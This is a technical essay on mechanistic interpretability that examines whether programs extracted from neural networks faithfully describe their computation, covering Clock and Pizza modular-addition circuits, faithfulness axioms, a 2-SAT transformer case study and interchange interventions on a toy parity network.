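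Clock and Pizza can both be illustrated on a 12-hour dial, where each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the dial. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 15°, as do the midpoints of 0 and 1, 4 and 9, and every other pair that sums to one o'clock. Doubling the line's angle gives 30°. Pizza fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The trained network compensated by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

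The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU units can compute. It uses them to double the angle through the approximation |cos θ| - |sin θ| ≈ cos 2θ.

Both networks answered every problem correctly, so comparing their answers could not separate them. Comparing their logits could. A logit is the score that a network gives to a possible answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a candidate answer c, the logits from one circle are

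Clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)| \* cos(w(a + b - c))

Both scores are highest for the correct c, but Pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On the dial, Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3, while Pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

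Even the logits do not identify the exact steps. Zhong and colleagues prove in their supplementary material that the factor cos(w(a - b)/2) appears in every combination of the sines and cosines of the two angles that stays the same when a and b are swapped. They therefore define Pizza by this pattern in the logits rather than by a particular circuit, so the logit test identifies a family of algorithms.

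The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. As Zhong and colleagues mixed more ordinary attention into constant attention, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks changed at a higher share of ordinary attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and how those networks add remains largely unexplained.

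Changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, can also lead to a different computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained four networks to add modulo 113. All four reached a test loss below 0.0000004, but they used different frequencies, which are whole numbers that set how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on a circle. One network used 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18.

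Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard them as two implementations of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. In the approximate form, units with one frequency respond to a group of candidate answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies gives the correct answer the highest score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

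Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the claim that the two kinds of attention produce distinct circuits. They grouped all the neurons in each representation, compared the shapes across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the representations are equivalent.

The earlier claim, by McCracken and colleagues, is compatible with the measurements from 2023, because implementations of the same general method can produce different logits. The later claim contradicts Zhong and colleagues. The claim that an extracted program is the network's algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of detail. A program that multiplies coordinates describes Clock but not Pizza, while a program that combines evidence from several circles may describe both. Output tests are enough to check the coarsest description, "adds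 modulo 59".

### Group multiplication: accounts that needed revision

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations. The network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to predict the reordering that results from doing one and then the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that their networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues, later studying the same kind of network, concluded that its units respond to cosets, which are sets of related permutations, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4.

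In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts described individual units correctly but did not explain how the units combine to produce the answer. The matrix account left the ReLU computations unexplained. The coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. They proposed a more detailed account, in which the matrices permute a small set of vectors that the network learned.

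They tested each account by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proof starts from an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Where the correct answer's margin is larger than that bound, the real network must also be right. A good account makes this faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, because it shows that many pairs behave alike.

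Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and confirmed, by running every pair, that their average accuracy was 100%. The coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all of them. The new account gave a bound close to 100% for about half and 0% for most of the others, in about a third of the time needed to run every pair. A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But the researchers identified ways in which many of the networks with a bound of 0% departed from the new account. The networks had the same architecture, task and accuracy, yet the most complete account available explained only about half of them.

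### What an experiment can establish

*Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to report the parity of the bits read so far, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find how many units carried the parity in each network, the paper used interchange interventions, which replace some activations with those from another input. It looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement made the output follow the other input's parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

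They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in random seed. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five needed two, though some of them needed three with a threshold of 95%. These sizes depend on the threshold, and different sizes do not prove that the algorithms differ, since two networks could compute parity by the same steps and store it in different numbers of units.

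The paper also gives a general account of which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish. Take a claim that is true of a network with mechanism θ, and consider every mechanism θ' for which it would be false. The information distance is

D\* = max over w of min over θ' of [sum over a of w_a \* KL(P_θ,a, P_θ',a)]

Here a is one of the available tests, and w_a is the share of trials spent on it. P_θ,a is the distribution of results that θ produces on test a. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average trial gives for θ over θ'. The minimum selects the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum selects the best division of trials.

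A procedure that accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept a true one eventually, needs at least ln(1/α) / D\* trials on average. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so a distance D\* of 0.01 requires at least about 300 trials on average. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough, because a procedure with that error rate accepts the claim at most 5% of the time even when it is true.

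One example is the claim that the original three-bit network adds all three bits. This claim is false for a rival, the second parity network, which gives the same outputs on all eight inputs, so every divergence is zero and D\* is zero. They are also zero for the paper's two small systems with identical behaviour, a noisy recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, when an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two updates later. Recording all four units instead of one reduces the number of trials needed for odds of 20 to 1 from about 17 to about four.

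Even with access to a network's internals, mechanisms with very different internal organisation can produce identical recordings if the experimenter never records one of the four units. The number of interventions needed to support a claim also depends on its logical form. Researchers can show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient by finding one such set, but to show that no smaller set is sufficient, they have to rule out every individual head and every pair. In the language models, this took about 1,000 interventions for the individual heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for the pairs. Halving the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold requires about four times as many interventions. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, relying on the success rate in a batch of 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time.

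### How many explanations fit one network

Showing that one explanation fits a network is much easier than showing that no other does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the XOR of two bits.

They first removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed xor perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate that always agreed with the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. One unit can have several readings. For example, a unit with the activation x1 + x2 can take the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate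 if we count only 2. Later units rule out some of these readings, but often not all.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for xor and searched the network for places where the algorithms' variables might be. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm. So more than one explanation can match what happens inside a network, as well as its outputs.

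Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced both numbers. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

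These totals are not counts of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and many of their circuits overlap. Someone who wants to know only which gates the network uses could merge many of the entries. But the result for two candidate algorithms doesn't depend on how the explanations are counted, because both passed perfectly in the same network. It is less clear how far the result extends to language models, since nobody can enumerate their circuits.

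### A replacement that memorises

Researchers also build substitutes for single layers. A transcoder is a substitute in which only a few units are active on any input, which makes it easier to interpret. Training brings its outputs close to the layer's, but it may produce them by other means. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he describes as very preliminary, gives an example in which the layer's own mechanism is known. The layer computes the absolute value of each input:

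y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder now also learned a unit that adds the following to the output:

p \* ReLU(λ(p·x) - b)

The product p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and training sets the numbers λ and b. If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, the unit is active only when that sum exceeds 2, and at p it adds (1, 1, 1). The original layer has no unit that responds specifically to p.

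When the layer itself has not memorised the point p, such a unit can form only if p recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalises active units. The ordinary solution uses three active units at p, but the memorising unit can replace all three there, which lowers the penalty every time p appears.

Both solutions give the same outputs at p, but the outputs respond differently to a small change in the input. If x1 rises from 1 to 1.01, the layer raises only y1, whereas the memorising unit, acting alone, raises all three outputs to 1.01. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising unit's has ones in all nine entries.

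Olah therefore suggests penalising the sum of squared differences between the two Jacobians, which is 6 in this example. Computing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, but multiplying both by random vectors gives an estimate of the sum with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising unit, though the ordinary units for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

He also notes that units with large weights and very negative biases can change the Jacobian while being barely active, so a transcoder can use them to reduce the new penalty with little loss of sparsity. He adds that a perfect match may not be desirable, because networks often spread a feature over several units that also serve other features, and this adds small components to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out.

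A Jacobian depends only on a network's outputs at and around a point, so matching Jacobians is a more detailed output test. This test reveals a lot about a single ReLU layer, because the Jacobian is a sum of terms built from the input and output weights of the active units. But two networks that agree on every real-valued input have the same Jacobians wherever these exist, however much their internal steps differ. The penalty therefore could not detect the two cancelling units added to the three-bit network.

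### Ways to narrow the choice

One way to exclude more programs is to compare them with the network after every step. Olah points out that each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to reproduce the activations that follow it, which limits how far it can diverge. He expects that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would have to be the same algorithm.

That is plausible, but only if the test includes inputs on which the steps differ. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number into the next position. Both turn 3 1 2 into 1 3 2 and then into 1 2 3. They differ on 3 2 1, where bubble sort's first swap gives 2 3 1 and selection sort's gives 1 2 3. Comparing steps also does not show what happens within a step, which is where Olah's memorising unit arose.

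Another option is to choose the simplest program, but which program is simplest depends on the language. COUNT is shorter in a language with a remainder operation, and SEQUENTIAL is shorter in one with xor. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity or sparsity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

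Trained networks are not always simple either. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) kept training three modular-addition networks long after they had learned the task, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. One circle is enough in principle, but the number of circles in each network grew towards the maximum of 26, because the penalty favours spreading the work over many circles. If one circle needs a weight of 1 to produce a clear answer, its squared weight is 1. Four equally useful circles with a weight of 1/4 each produce the same answer, but their squared weights add up to 1/4. The simplest program that matched these networks' outputs would therefore have described their computation badly.

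If independently trained networks converged on the same mechanism, we might be able to infer that mechanism from the task alone. Schiffman presents evidence for some convergence. Three transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, and their weights had almost nothing in common. But in each transformer, a three-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional hidden state was necessary and sufficient for the task, and these parts carried nearly the same information after a change of coordinates. In six language models, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural.

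This supports a shared mechanism at a coarse level of description. At a finer level, Schiffman's own modular-addition networks all used rotations but differed in which ones and how many. Researchers also had to look inside the networks to discover what they shared. Convergence could justify inferring a mechanism from outputs only for tasks and architectures where someone has already established that networks converge. The Clock and Pizza results show how changing the attention mechanism can undermine such an inference.

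For some purposes, the choice among mechanisms doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that an explanation could be judged by whether it helps people predict or control the network. If someone only wants to replace the three-bit network on binary inputs, all three programs are equally good. Control is more demanding because it often involves changing the network's parts. For example, nobody could have predicted from the eight original outputs that disabling h3 would change the output for 1 1 1 from 1 to -1 and leave the other seven unchanged.

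## Faithfulness as agreement of intermediate steps

To find out whether a program follows a network's steps, we can stop the network partway, read the program's intermediate value from the activations, and compare it with the value that the program itself computes on the same input. In the three-bit network, the only place to do this is the hidden layer. Its activations h1, h2 and h3 depend only on the sum s, so they are identical for any two inputs with the same sum:

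| s | h1, h2, h3 | inputs | c in COUNT | t in SEQUENTIAL | r in TABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 001, 010, 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 011, 101, 110 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 111 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The reading is exact for COUNT, because c = h1 on all eight inputs. It can't be exact for SEQUENTIAL, because when s is 1 or 2, the best guess is t = 1, which is right for only two of the three inputs with that sum. Any method that uses only the hidden layer therefore gets t right on at most six of the eight inputs, and the formula h1 - h2 - h3 reaches that limit. SEQUENTIAL must also carry x3 to its next step, but h2 - h3 gives x3 correctly on the same six inputs, so the score stays the same. For TABLE, rows with the same sum have the same hidden values, so the best possible score is one input per sum,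 or four of eight.

Someone who ignores the network and always guesses t = 1 is right on four out of eight. Using the hidden layer raises this to six only because t is correlated with the sum. For r, the hidden layer raises the best score from one in eight to four in eight. Reading a variable from the activations with better-than-chance accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network computes it.

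### What a claim of faithfulness has to state

To define faithfulness, we split the network into successive parts and the program into the same number of steps, and choose an alignment map that reads the program's values from the activations after each part. The program is faithful with error ε if, after every part, the values read from the activations equal the program's values on at least a fraction 1 - ε of inputs from a distribution D. Palumbo and colleagues also require that the network's output stay the same, with the same tolerance, when the program's values replace the activations.

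Whether a program counts as faithful to a network depends on the division into parts, the alignment map, the distribution and the tolerated error. A claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it states all four, because changing any one of them can reverse the result.

If we treat the whole network as a single part, we can compare only outputs, and all three programs are faithful with error zero. If we add a boundary at the hidden layer, only COUNT is faithful. A finer division can exclude some versions of COUNT too. For example, one version finds the remainder by subtracting 2 until the number is below 2, so on 1 1 1 it goes from 3 to 1. If we split the network's output sum into separate additions and compare each running total directly with the program's current number, the network goes from 3 to 3 - 4 = -1 and then to -1 + 2 = 1. The program has no step with the value -1, so this version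 of COUNT is faithful when we compare layers but not when we compare individual additions.

The alignment map matters because it can compute the program's variables itself. If a layer gives every input different activations, a map can identify the input from them and then look up the value of any variable in any program. SEQUENTIAL and TABLE fail at the hidden layer only because that layer gives some different inputs the same activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for tests that intervene on the network. Under fairly weak conditions, including that different inputs produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm.

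Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a case where this helps. The network computes 1/x at some step, but the program has x there. An unrestricted map could turn 1/x back into x, while a linear one can do so for at most two values of x. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. The restriction can also exclude good programs if it applies to the translation from program values back to activations. In the three-bit network, for example, the output layer is linear but c mod 2 is not, so no linear translation of c could give the right output for every sum.

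*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds the condition that activations the map labels the same must lead to the same output under intervention. A map that recorded only whether h1 is positive would break this condition, because it would give sums of 1 and 2 the same label even though the network's outputs for them differ.

The input distribution can matter just as much. If x3 is always 0, the remaining four inputs have sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and t is 0, 1, 1 and 0. We can then read t exactly from the hidden layer, and SEQUENTIAL becomes faithful with zero error. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes choosing the distribution deliberately, requiring faithfulness on the inputs that matter and allowing a more abstract account of the others.

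Whether an interpretation counts as valid depends on the tolerated error ε, so calling it valid without giving ε tells the reader very little. SEQUENTIAL passes on all eight inputs with an ε of 0.3, and every program passes with an ε of 1.

### The four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues turn the definition into four conditions, which they call axioms. They use two functions at each boundary. The abstraction function α_i is an alignment map that turns the activations after part i into program values. The concretization function γ_i turns program values into activations that the rest of the network can process. For COUNT, α_1 returns h1, and γ_1 turns c = 3 into the activations (3, 2, 1).

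For an input x, let n_i be the network's activations after part i, and p_i the program's values after step i when it runs from the beginning. Let q_i be the result of a mixed run, which takes the network's activations just before part i, translates them into program values, and applies only step i of the program. Finally, let R_i stand for all the parts of the network after part i. The axioms must hold for every i, with x drawn from D:

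- Prefix equivalence: Pr[α_i(n_i) = p_i] ≥ 1 - ε
- Component equivalence: Pr[α_i(n_i) = q_i] ≥ 1 - ε
- Prefix replaceability: Pr[R_i(γ_i(p_i)) = N(x)] ≥ 1 - ε
- Component replaceability: Pr[R_i(γ_i(q_i)) = N(x)] ≥ 1 - ε

Prefix equivalence compares the network's state with the program's after both have run up to the same point. When that point is the end of the computation, prefix equivalence is the same as behavioural match. Component equivalence runs one step of the program on the network's own state, so it tests that step alone. The replaceability axioms concern the final output. In prefix replaceability, the program runs up to some point and the network finishes the computation. In component replaceability, one step of the program replaces one part of the network, and the network does the rest.

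The two kinds of axiom lead to different results in the three-bit network. At the hidden layer, the equivalence error is 0 for COUNT, 25% for SEQUENTIAL and 50% for TABLE, as the reading test showed, but the replaceability error is 0 for all three. For example, γ_1 can turn TABLE's row number r = 6 into (2, 1, 0), the activations for a sum of 2, from which the output layer computes the correct answer. It can likewise turn SEQUENTIAL's state t = 0, x3 = 0 into (0, 0, 0), and the other three states work the same way. A researcher who tested only replaceability would therefore accept all three programs. Palumbo and colleagues make this criticism of earlier intervention methods, which compare outputs and tend not to check the internal states directly.

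### Values that the network does not use

Checking the internal states has its own weakness, because a value may be present in the activations without affecting the output. Suppose we add a fourth hidden unit, h4 = 4\*x1 + 2\*x2 + x3, and give it an output weight of zero. The network's outputs don't change, and h4 equals TABLE's row number r, so α_1 can read r from h4 without error. TABLE then satisfies all four axioms with ε = 0, even though the network still computes parity from h1, h2 and h3.

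The replaceability axioms do not detect this because γ_1 supplies the whole hidden layer. Given r, it can compute the correct h1, h2 and h3 as well as h4. If γ_1 set only h4 and left the other units at their averages (1.5, 0.625 and 0.125), the output would be 0.5 for every input and TABLE would fail. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and this example supports their caution. They also report a second concern about probes, the classifiers that researchers train to read a feature from activations: a probe may have learned to compute the feature itself.

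One response is to set stricter criteria for saying that activations represent a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. And it must be possible to misrepresent the property, meaning that copying in activations from another input makes the network treat the present input as if it had the property. The unit h4 meets only the first criterion. Removing it or giving it a value from another input has no effect. Both checks need an intervention on h4 alone, which none of the four axioms includes.

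### A transformer that tests logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that decides whether 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses over at most five variables, and each clause joins two variables or their negations by "or", as in (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2). A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so trying them all is feasible.

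They generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, checked them with the solver Z3, and used 60% for training. The transformer has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and reached 99.76% accuracy on the test formulas. They used a separate set of 200,000 formulas, split in the same proportions, to extract and test the program.

The extracted program has three steps. First, it parses the text into a list of clauses, a step based on the attention patterns. In the first layer, the second variable of each clause attended mainly to itself and the variable before it, and the second layer attended mainly to those positions. The program then evaluates the formula under various assignments. Only 34 of the 512 hidden units in the second layer had an appreciable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each was more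 active when particular assignments satisfied the formula. Finally, the program takes a logical OR, returning "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is on.

The researchers wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simpler list version, a unit is on if any assignment in a short list satisfies the formula. The tree version uses decision trees with at most four leaves, which can also include exceptions. For unit 36, the list version requires the formula to be true under TTFFF (the first two variables true and the rest false). The tree version also requires the formula to be false under FTFTF.

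To compare the program with the network, they also had to build the translating functions. After the first layer, α_1 compares the activations for each clause with a typical vector for every possible clause and returns the closest match, while γ_1 puts the typical vectors back. After the hidden units, α_2 counts a unit as on if its activation exceeds 0.5. In the other direction, γ_2 gives each "on" unit an activation of 2 and replaces the information that bypasses these units with an average. These were the errors:

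| axiom | parsing | evaluation (tree / list) | final OR (tree / list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
| component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
| component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

Each figure is the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If the true error rate were that high, a test would find this few mismatches or fewer only 5% of the time. The parsing step had no mismatches in 80,000 test formulas, so its bound is about 3/80,000, or 0.004%. With a test set this large, the bounds for the larger errors are only about 0.2 percentage points above the observed rates, so sampling error is a minor concern.

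The parsing result depends on treating "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. If the order must also match, the error rises from 0.004% to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the two clauses mean the same thing and the second layer treats them almost identically. But the parser is then faithful only about which literals a clause contains, and not about their order.

The list version predicts the network's answers better than the tree version, with a match of at least 99.7% against 98.7%, but it describes the hidden units less accurately, getting their on-off pattern wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas. Ranking the two by behavioural match would therefore favour the less faithful one. The published conditions suggest part of the reason for the tree version's lower match. In that version, no unit turns on for a formula whose only satisfying assignment is TFTFF or TTTFT, so the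 program wrongly calls the formula unsatisfiable. The lists cover both assignments.

The error rates of 18.2% and 30.9% count a single wrong unit out of 34 as a mismatch. If the units' errors were independent, these rates would correspond to errors of only about 0.6% and 1.1% per unit.

The final OR is also less exact than its low error suggests. The second layer's attention by itself lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to almost 6 points. Each of the 34 hidden units raises it by at least 2.9 times the unit's activation, so a unit at 2 adds at least 5.8 points, about enough to decide the answer alone. A unit at 0.5 may add only about 1.5. In the real network, several moderately active units often have to act together, so the last step is a weighted sum with a threshold. When the researchers did not raise "on" units to 2, replacing the first two parts changed the answer on up to 24.9%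 of formulas in the tree version and 13.5% in the list version. Activations of 0.6 and 2 both count as "on" but have different effects, so α_2 violates the condition that equal labels lead to equal outputs.

### How errors build up

Component tests can give good results for a program that goes wrong when its steps run in sequence. Each component test starts from the network's own state, so it never exposes a step to the mistakes of earlier steps. If every step has a component equivalence error of at most ε, the error after i steps could be as high as iε. If the mistakes at different steps are independent, the guarantee improves to 1 - (1 - ε)^i. With an ε of 1%, this gives:

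| steps | guaranteed limit on prefix error | limit if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

After a hundred steps, the guarantee is empty. Replaceability doesn't have even a weak guarantee without further assumptions. Palumbo and colleagues can derive one only if γ exactly reverses α and every part of the network is invertible, so that two different internal states never lead to the same output.

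They also measured the effect by damaging their own program. In the tree version, they replaced each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time. A formula has ten clauses, so about 9.6% of formulas should end up with at least one replaced clause, and the measured prefix error after parsing was 9.55%. The component errors of the later steps stayed at 18.2% for evaluation and 0.4% for the final OR. But the prefix errors rose from 18.2% to 21.2% after evaluation and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the final answer.

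So the component tests of the later steps didn't detect the damage, but most of it had disappeared by the end. One wrong clause often leaves the formula's satisfiability unchanged, and the OR discards most of the information about which units are on. A researcher therefore can't calculate a program's overall error from the errors of its steps, and has to run the steps together to measure it.

Replacing one part at a time can also hide mistakes when a network has spare copies of the same computation. If two attention heads pass on the same name and later layers can use either, a program may describe one head wrongly without changing the output, because the other still supplies the name. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger axiom that covers replacing any set of parts at once, but they know of no efficient way to check it, and twenty parts have about a million possible sets.

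### Modular addition re-examined

The second case study used the single-block transformer, trained to add modulo 113, in which Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock algorithm. Their program converts a and b into sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angles, and picks the candidate answer with the highest total Clock score. Nanda and colleagues had compared individual steps with parts of the network and replaced individual parts. According to Palumbo and colleagues, they had not run the steps in sequence, which the prefix axioms require.

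Palumbo and colleagues divided the network into three matching parts and learned linear functions for α and γ from the training examples. The axioms require exact equality, but two continuous numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers first had to decide which numbers to treat as equal. They rounded the sines and cosines of a and b to three decimal places. For the sines and cosines of the summed angles, they treated two states as equal if swapping them affected neither the program's output nor the network's. With these choices, they found no mismatches in the test set, and the upper bound on ε was 0.000335.

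That result is stronger evidence about the network's outputs than about its intermediate steps. If two states count as equal whenever they have the same later effect, the equivalence axioms for that step add little to a test of outputs. When the researchers instead rounded the sines and cosines of the summed angles to one decimal place, ε for the equivalence axioms rose to 1. They acknowledge the trade-off and conclude that the network does not represent the program's values exactly.

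However, ε can be 1 even when the values are close, because all ten numbers, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, have to agree after rounding. If each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree on only 0.1% of inputs. The typical size of the difference would be more informative than either value of ε. The study adds good evidence that the program's steps work in sequence and can replace the network's parts, but how closely the network follows the trigonometry in the middle remains open.

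### Does every network embody an explanation?

The axioms test a proposed program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which a proposed program can get right or wrong. This implicit explanation consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations, and they call its idealised form the ur-explanation. A proposed explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, this means that the intermediate activations it predicts for each layer closely match the real ones on data from a given distribution. This definition specifies the division (by layers) and the distribution, but not the map or the tolerated error.

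Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network's accurate predictions on new data would be equally surprising if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

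The argument from successful generalisation is weaker for networks that do not generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics. Such a network still has an explanation in a trivial sense, because a complete record of its arithmetic on an input shows why it gave that output, but the record is as hard to read as the weights. It is unclear whether every network also has a compact explanation, and the argument gives no reason to expect one for a network that has memorised its answers.

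Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to defend. Predictive success may show that an explanation is roughly true, but two different explanations can both be roughly true. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass every intervention test in one very small network. Researchers may be able to merge some of these algorithms into a single account, but they would have to choose which differences to ignore.

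Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and they add that one also needs a metric for precision. This fits the measurements in both case studies, where the error for a single step rose from almost zero to 85% or 100% when the researchers changed what counted as equal. It also limits the claim of uniqueness, because a network could have at most one ur-explanation for each choice of precision and metric.

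## Faithfulness tested by intervention, and how a wrong program can pass

A network can carry a value in its activations without using it, so reading activations alone cannot show that a program is faithful. Researchers therefore also change the value and observe the effect on the output. If the three-bit network uses the sum of its inputs as COUNT does, replacing that sum with the sum from another input should have the same effect on the network's output as on COUNT's.

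The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use in *Causal Abstraction* as a common framework for many ways of studying networks, from ablation to circuit analysis. They expect it to support strict tests because researchers can measure and change every number inside a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather.

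### Interchange interventions

In causal abstraction, the program and the network are both causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the other rules alone. According to Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a program is an abstraction of a network if the following holds for every input x and every intervention I on the network:

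τ(N_I(x)) = P_τ(I)(τ(x))

Here τ translates the network's states and interventions into the program's. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the program.

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, so researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that stand for some variable v. Then they run it on another input, the base, but put the recorded activations in place of its own and let the network finish. In the program, they set v to the value it has on the source and run the rest on the base. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is how often the two outputs agree:

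IIA = Pr[N(b←s) = P(b←s)], with b and s drawn from D

N(b←s) is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, and P(b←s) is the program's. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the comparison is an ordinary test of behavioural match. Many other swaps also leave the program's output unchanged, so a network can score moderately well even if the intervention has no effect on it. In the three-bit example, leaving the network unchanged would give each of the three programs an IIA of 50%.

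### The three programs under intervention

Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose we align each program's intermediate variable with the whole hidden layer. A swap then replaces all of the base's hidden activations with the source's. The output depends only on these activations, so the network always returns the parity of the source.

| program | its output after the swap | pairs that agree | IIA |
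|---|---|---|---|
| COUNT | c of the source, mod 2 | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| SEQUENTIAL | t of the source xor x3 of the base | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| TABLE | stored entry in row r of the source | 64 of 64 | 100% |

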